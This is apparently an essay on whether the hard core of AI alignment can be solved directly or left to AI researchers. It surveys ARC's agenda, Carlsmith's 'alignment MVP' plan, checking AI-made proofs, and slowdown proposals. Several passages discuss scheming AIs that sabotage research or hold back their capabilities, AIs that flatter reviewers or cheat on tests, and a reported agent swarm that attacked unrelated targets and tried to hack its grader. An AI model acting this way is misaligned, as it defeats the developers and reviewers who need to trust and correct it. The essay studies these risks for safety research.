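Sampling assumes that the other billion numbers are like the first thousand. The mechanistic estimate treats each unchecked number as equally likely to score +1 or −1, so the thousand checked ones barely move it from zero. It is much closer here because the true average is very near zero.

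Mechanistic estimates have a clear advantage for an AI that might be behaving well only because people are testing it, but it is unclear whether they can be accurate. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some mechanistic method is at least as good as sampling, on average over networks with random parameters. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC has found such a method for a simple type of network. The method tracks statistics of the inputs through each layer and computes the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs.

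An earlier project studied real trained models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on estimating how likely a model is to produce a very rare output, reports that methods that look inside the model beat naive sampling. The team has since moved to simpler networks with random parameters. Another Alignment Research Center researcher wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress there in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since 2022.

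But dangerous networks will contain learned structure, which random networks lack. ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure, and the researcher who describes the plan says continued failure at this would be "a huge red flag". The part of the agenda closest to ELK, detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, is mostly set aside for now because nobody has managed to turn the hope into a precise mathematical conjecture. Wentworth warned in 2022 that finding the right statement could be the hard part, and ARC has now run into that difficulty.

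Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says its plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network has learned isn't much harder than training the network, which he gives less than an even chance. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

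ARC's approach is a long shot, but Christiano says that if it doesn't work, there is a significant chance he will know within 6 to 12 months. A doubtful part would be a bad place to start if its failure took 20 years to discover. He also argues against waiting to see how current methods break down. He thinks a model that hacks into a company to earn reward differs from one that would take over a government mainly in how smart it is, so watching the second would teach researchers little that is conceptually new. He finds that the guess about future AI he wrote down in 2016 describes 2026 well.

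Even so, he doesn't recommend that everyone do this. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a bit going to the most promising new methods.

### Advice from people who attack the core directly

Wentworth calls his principle "Tackle the Hamming Problems, Don't Avoid Them", after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues why they weren't working on the most important problems in their fields. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth says a researcher can find the hard parts by trying naive ideas and seeing which obstacles keep blocking them and have no known solution. Once a researcher can recognise these obstacles, they have little more to learn from naive ideas. His examples are understanding agency better and understanding what happens inside neural networks.

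He then tells researchers to make their vague ideas precise, which he considers most of the work. His project on abstraction began with some examples and a rough story that people discard most details of a thing and keep only the information that is relevant far away from it. He spent most of his effort finding a definition that fitted the examples and let him prove that the story was true. He warns that some people never get past the vague stage and others settle on a definition too early.

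Wentworth and Christiano agree that examples matter and that vague ideas have to become sharper, but they differ on how much to trust an idea while it is still vague. One commenter on the *Principles* post said that people who trust only precise ideas can formalise what is easy to formalise, set aside the rest, decide that the rest can't matter much, and finally conclude that it doesn't exist.

tsvibt, giving advice to newcomers in November 2025, recommends playing Builder/Breaker mainly on complete proposals for a safe and useful AGI. People who look only at components don't learn about what tsvibt calls shell games, after the trick in which the pea is never under the cup you lift. For example, suppose a plan has a monitor that catches dangerous actions as long as the AI's reports are honest, and a training method that keeps the reports honest as long as the monitor catches every lie. Each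 component looks fine if the other one works, and the difficulty is in neither of them.

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues isolate one obstacle by assuming the best about the AI assistants that teach people science, including that they honestly describe what they find. This is a sensible way to study a single step, and Christiano has said that ARC looks at whole plans too. But if the same difficulty would arise in training the assistants, solving ELK for the vault might only move the problem to them.

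tsvibt suggests breaking five proposals before inventing any, and doing perhaps five or ten times as much of this as one otherwise would. When a proposal fails, a researcher should guess at a sweeping lesson, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to find an exception. tsvibt also thinks that people who discuss only tidy empirical or mathematical questions will get nowhere, because minds are big and strange and researchers have to talk about them as minds. Nor can newcomers read up on the important problems first, since in tsvibt's view nobody has managed to write them down. If that's right, stating the problem is a large part of the work, as Wentworth argued.

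### Whether anyone has a reasonable attack

Hamming also set the "reasonable attack" condition that a commenter put to Mayer. He said he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have been spectacular, because they had no reasonable attack on any of them. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) quotes the biologist Peter Medawar making a similar point in 1967. He called research "the art of the soluble" and wrote that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve.

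Hamming's advice to leave alone problems with no reasonable attack, such as time travel, fits badly with the principle named after him. Wentworth writes that if a problem seems pretty solvable, it probably isn't one of the hard parts. Taken literally, that would steer people towards the problems Hamming told them to leave alone. The best defence of the principle is that an attack doesn't have to be a solution. In 2021 nobody knew how to solve ELK, but Christiano and colleagues had a reasonable attack because they could propose a method, break it and learn something. The sharp left turn is a less clear case. Researchers can test how well good behaviour carries over in current models, but nobody has yet used the idea to break and improve a detailed plan, as ARC did with the vault example in its ELK work.

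Carnehl and Schneider's economic model shows when it pays to work far beyond what people know. In the model, questions lie along a line and nearby questions have similar answers. The further a question is from anything known, the less certain people are about its answer and the more effort it takes to find it. In the simplest version, uncertainty (measured as variance) grows in proportion to distance, so a question 5 steps beyond the last known answer has an uncertainty of 5. If someone first answers the question 10 steps out, the one at 5 lies between two known answers, and its uncertainty falls to

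$$\frac{5 \times (10-5)}{10} = 2.5.$$

A distant discovery may therefore have little immediate use but still make later research easier. Carnehl and Schneider find that such "moonshots" are worth funding if society is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. They also find that the funder has to reward discoveries, because paying researchers' costs won't lead them to choose distant questions.

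Neither condition suits alignment very well. If powerful AI arrives soon, there may be no time to fill the gap. A funder who wants to reward a solution to the sharp left turn also has to recognise that solution before any AI has gone through it.

The hard part may also be impossible as stated. adamShimi raised this in a comment on Wentworth's principles, and suggested that a researcher who suspects it should try to prove it. He noted that in theoretical computer science, an impossibility proof often just means that people need to pose the problem a little differently.

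ARC has met a case like this. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no one with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network's parameters were scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's researchers therefore want to watch the network's structure form during training, before anything can hide it. There is probably no method for reading every finished network, but looking for one led them to this approach.

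### The record so far

People have worked on the core of the alignment problem for more than a decade without solving it. Taken literally, Soares's guess that it would take three to six people a century amounts to 300 to 600 person-years of work. If the work could be divided perfectly, fifty people could do it in 6 to 12 years, so a team that started in 2022 would finish between 2028 and 2034. Research never divides that neatly, because later ideas depend on earlier ones. Soares hoped instead that early breakthroughs would lead to others. But his estimate of a century is for a tiny team, so it doesn't measure how long the problem must take.

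The people who know this work best have nevertheless become less inclined to rely on it. MIRI turned to policy in 2024, and its *The Problem* describes human extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development. tsvibt puts stopping AGI ahead of solving alignment, and also considers the technical problem so hard that finding ways to make people more intelligent would be a better use of effort. These judgements depend on how much time is left before AGI as well as how hard the problem is, so someone who expected AGI in 2080 could accept tsvibt's view of the difficulty and still recommend the research.

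Work on agent foundations has continued since MIRI changed direction. Vanessa Kosoy, whom Soares counted among the researchers tackling the hard problem, works on a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Her employer, the Israeli nonprofit ALTER (2026), says she and her team have funding from British government bodies and Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027. When a commenter suggested that tsvibt debate someone more hopeful about agent foundations, tsvibt wasn't sure the two would disagree, since many people in the area might say it's a natural next step that could take a very long time, though some might expect it to work within a few decades.

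Research on natural abstractions has produced theorems that bear directly on the failure point. In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a result about two observers who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. It gives conditions under which one observer's variable must also be present, in some form, in the other's explanation. Take the temperature of the gas in a sealed box, for example. Once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one sample of the gas by examining another, distant sample, and either sample is enough to measure it. If a variable has both of these properties, any other set of hidden variables that fully accounts for the link between the samples must contain the same information.

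That gives a condition under which something like the direct translator has to exist, even if an AI's concepts look nothing like ours. It doesn't provide a way to find the translator in a trained network or to make training favor it over the human simulator. Nobody has shown that the concepts people most care about meet the condition.

More optimistic estimates of the field's progress mostly credit other work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, but still doesn't think the field is on track to finish before superintelligence arrives.

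## Whether the hard part can be left for later

If people aren't on course to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, they could try to have AI solve it for them. Developers would align near-term systems well enough to do research, and those systems would then work on the harder problem. The problem that would make an alignment plan fail would still have to be solved, but AI could solve it later.

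### The case for leaving it to AI

Carlsmith argues for this plan in another of his 2025 essays. He takes the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. It means an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

An aligned superintelligence would meet that definition, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building one. Anyone who thinks people could align a superintelligence unaided should expect them to manage an alignment MVP too, and people might manage an MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence. Carlsmith says he used to ask how hard alignment would be for people working alone, and now thinks that was the wrong question. Nobody expects people to build superintelligence without AI's help, because AI will do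 more and more of the work of making AI more capable. If safety work still depended on a small number of slow humans, he thinks they would probably run out of time unless AI development slowed a great deal.

To use invented numbers, a thousand copies of an AI researcher, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do about 830 person-years of work in a month. Soares's century of work by three to six people comes to 300 to 600 person-years. On these numbers, the AIs would do about as much in an afternoon as a newcomer who spends the next three years on the core of the problem.

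### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth regards leaving the hard parts to a future AI as the most common way of avoiding them. He objects that this plan hands over the part that matters. Developers would align the AI with methods that work on the easier parts, then depend on it for the part they don't understand. To rely on its answer, they would need either good reason to trust the AI or the ability to judge the answer themselves. Finding good reason to trust it is much of what they wanted help with, and judging the answer takes some of the understanding they had put off acquiring.

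Carlsmith suspects that many people resist the plan because they think people have to solve more of alignment before the handover than the plan's supporters have allowed for. Someone could even hold that aligning the alignment MVP involves nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith doubts this, because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own.

Soares's theory implies something close to it, though. He expects a system's good behaviour to fail once it can master new sciences largely by itself, and an AI that can do better research than the best alignment experts may already be past that point.

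### What people can check

In 2022 Leike argued that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. Carlsmith thinks this depends on the research. People can judge work by examining it or by looking at how it was produced. A physicist can check the equations in a string theory textbook, while everyone else has to go by who wrote it. Researchers usually have good reason to believe that their human colleagues are trying to do good work. They have less reason to believe this of an AI, so they have to rely more on examining the work itself.

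This kind of examination can fail even if the AI has no hostile aims. The AI may tell reviewers what they want to hear, or cheat on the tests. Reviewers may also have no idea how to judge its output, which Carlsmith calls cluelessness.

He sorts research by how people evaluate it. The table below follows his scheme but gives formal proof a row of its own.

| Kind of work | How people check it | Example in alignment | How the check can fail |
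|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | They measure it | Making a model cheat or flatter less often | The AI raises the score without fixing the fault |
| Experimental science | They run experiments and test predictions | Interpretability, or trials of ways to oversee AI | They misread the results, or can't afford the experiments |
| Formal proof | They or a computer check each step | ARC's mathematical conjectures | The theorem isn't the one they needed |
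| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Threat models, overall strategies, theories of agency | A persuasive mistake survives the argument |

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is experimental, and he is fairly optimistic about that part because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Companies also want AI to do biology and computer science, so they have commercial reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

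Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, where people have a poor record. Philosophers and futurists go on disagreeing because they never get to see the answer. The alignment debate is much the same. In 2022, Soares, Christiano and Wentworth argued over whether the sharp left turn was a clear enough idea to work on, and the field still hasn't settled the question. Developers who want expert-level alignment research have to ask "according to who?", as Carlsmith puts it, because the people reviewing an AI's proposed solution would be the same people who disagree now.

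The quantity of AI research makes weak reviewing more dangerous. Suppose AIs produce 1,000 proposed solutions, of which 10 are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the rest. The share of accepted proposals that are sound is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 990} \approx 0.08.$$

If half the proposals were sound, 90% of those the same reviewers accepted would be sound. Where only 8% of accepted proposals are sound, two further rounds of independent review would raise that to 88%, but the extra rounds achieve nothing if every reviewer misses the same flaws. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof solves this problem in one step, however many bad proofs the AIs produce.

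Carlsmith's remedy is to automate experimental research first. AI researchers could run huge numbers of trials to find out which oversight methods work, such as splitting an evaluation into small tasks or having AIs debate a result. They could also do far more interpretability work than people can. Developers would then use the improved methods to judge conceptual research. He grants that even the improved methods may not be good enough. For example, a large team of untrained people probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if they divided up the task and had AIs debate the work for them.

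His plan also requires that an alignment MVP can be built without major conceptual advances that only argument can test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it can, though he assumes superintelligence will require more conceptual work. If he is wrong, people will have to make those advances themselves or with weaker AIs, because they won't yet have an alignment MVP to help them. Soares's view that nobody knows how to aim a powerful system at anything suggests that Carlsmith is wrong. So researchers have good reason to start on the hard part now if they accept most of Soares's predictions, and much less reason if they expect today's methods to carry over to expert-level AI.

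### AIs that work against their reviewers

The problem gets harder if the AI is scheming, which here means secretly seeking power against its developers' wishes. A scheming AI might sabotage its research or hold back its best work so that nobody learns what it can do.

Carlsmith has sometimes come across the claim that any AI doing science at the level of the best humans would scheme by default, because it would reflect on what it really wants and find that this differs from what people want. He thinks early AIs that do research may well not scheme, especially if they resemble today's models, and that much research could consist of limited tasks that don't require an AI with long-term goals. If these AIs do scheme by default, developers might be able to detect and prevent it.

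As a last resort, developers could use an AI that might be scheming, but only for work they can check very thoroughly, and only while blocking its other ways to do harm. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would rather slow development. This approach is also least useful where Wentworth thinks help is most needed, because a conceptual argument is easier to sabotage than a proof.

Recent incidents suggest that the worry is realistic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. The incident doesn't show that the agents had long-term plans for power. But large numbers of AIs doing research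 in parallel would be much like a swarm, and if they could tamper with their evaluations, the results would be unreliable.

### What the results in mathematics show

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that the proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge didn't publish them.

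The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Its checks answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement rather than a different one, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese science news site 科学网, reports that dozens of people compiled the code independently. The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where specialists in Lean and in number theory had already reviewed it.

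This case is a very strong demonstration that people can use research they don't understand. Nobody has to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. Lean would have rejected a false step even if the model had inserted it deliberately, so the case also fits Carlsmith's last resort.

But it matters a lot that mathematicians agreed on the statement before anyone had a proof. Alignment researchers have no agreed statement of the sharp left turn problem, so they couldn't answer even the first of Buzzard's questions about a supposed solution. ARC is in between. Its matching sampling principle is close to the kind of claim that AI might now prove or refute, and a proof could save its researchers years. But ARC has set aside the part of its work nearest to ELK because nobody could state it precisely enough, and a faster prover wouldn't help with that.

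AI could also help find the statement. Many attempts to make an idea precise fail because somebody finds a counterexample or shows that the definition has an absurd consequence, and AI can now find such flaws quickly. That could make a theorist such as Wentworth, who says he spends most of his effort looking for the right definition, much more productive. Someone still has to judge whether a definition that passes every test captures what people wanted from a safe AI.

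The history of the proof gives some support for starting early. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance and the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt. One number theorist said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Claude worked from a large body of theory that people had already built and checked. Alignment research has far less theory to draw on, and today's researchers can add to it even if an AI eventually finishes the work.

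AI is also speeding up AI development, the work that makes the problem urgent. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data on Anthropic's models, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica also reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

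Much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it can't show that AI has become twice as good at judging an alignment strategy. That limitation counts against the plan to leave the hard part to AI. Carlsmith took some comfort from the thought that poor evaluation would slow capabilities research as well as alignment research. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. If capabilities research can keep improving mainly through tasks that are easy to score, it will pull ahead of the conceptual part of alignment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If that extrapolation held, a plan that automates experiments first and conceptual work afterwards would have little time to work.

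### Overseeing systems smarter than people

Several people who work on alignment grew more relaxed before these results. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough and developers can fail many times and learn from it. David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

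Three researchers close to the daily work were more guarded in the same article. Leike thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models, but he says the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how well today's methods will work on it. Basic methods of using AI to help people oversee AI have worked better than Greenblatt expected, though developers have put less effort into them than he hoped. He expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond people in quality of thought.

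All three therefore expect a serious difficulty that current successes don't address, as Soares does, but unlike him they think work on present models prepares for it. Hubinger values "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misbehave so they can test remedies on them. These also let researchers work on a failure point before they reach it, provided the artificial fault resembles the real one.

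Their remarks are compatible with Carlsmith's plan, since an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts. The plan needs a period in which AIs are good enough to do the research and people can still check it. How long that period lasts depends on the pace of progress. If that period would have lasted a year at the old rate, the doubled rate METR reports would cut it to six months.

Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that people could reduce it to 7% with political will, international coordination and much more investment in safety. Leike similarly warns that a solvable problem isn't yet solved. Neither position supports putting off the work, and at most they support changing who does it.

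### Slowing development to gain time

Developers could also leave the hard part for later by slowing AI development, which would give researchers more time to work on it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models could teach researchers so much that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

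In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would make developers wait after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. It has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

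Three recent posts estimate what such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress, so the two sets of figures aren't independent. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15% cap to shift companies' computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety research.

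| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
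| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Rapid AI-driven acceleration of AI research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Anthropic's training delay gains so little because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The figure also leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves by spending the six weeks on alignment and security, which was the purpose of the delay. A waiting period also has a limited effect, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

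None of the waiting periods provides the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Larsen and Dean think even their year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange something more lasting. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which requires an agreement with China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a slowdown by American companies alone could use up their lead before it gained two years.

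### Years of thought in a few months

Soares has argued that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, because each idea depends on earlier ones. If so, the thousand AI researchers would help less than their total output implies. Together they do 830 person-years of work in a month, but no single line of thought gets more than ten months of work.

During the waiting period, Amodei's rule would stop developers from using the new model to improve capabilities, but they could still use it for alignment research. This would help the plan more than the length of the wait suggests, because if the model thinks ten times as fast as a person, 60 to 90 days gives it the equivalent of roughly 20 to 30 months of continuous human thought. But developers would know least about whether to trust the model during this period, so they would still have to check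 its results.

The checking may take most of the time. Suppose the core problem needs $T_0$ years of sequential work at human speed, and a share *s* of that is judgement that people must supply themselves. If AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole job takes

$$T = T_0\left(s + \frac{1-s}{k}\right).$$

If the job would take people 20 years, AI works 100 times as fast, and humans must still do 20% of the work, it takes about 4.2 years, nearly all of it human judgement. Gould and Bostock's 126 days would cover about a twelfth of that, Larsen and Dean's year about a quarter, and two years about half. If the human share is only 1%, the job takes about 145 days, and even a modest delay becomes valuable. These inputs are guesses, and any delay would add to the time developers already had before superintelligence. But once AI is this fast, reducing the human share shortens the job far more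 than making the AI faster. A precise statement of the problem would reduce that share by letting computers do much of the checking, and people can work on such a statement now.
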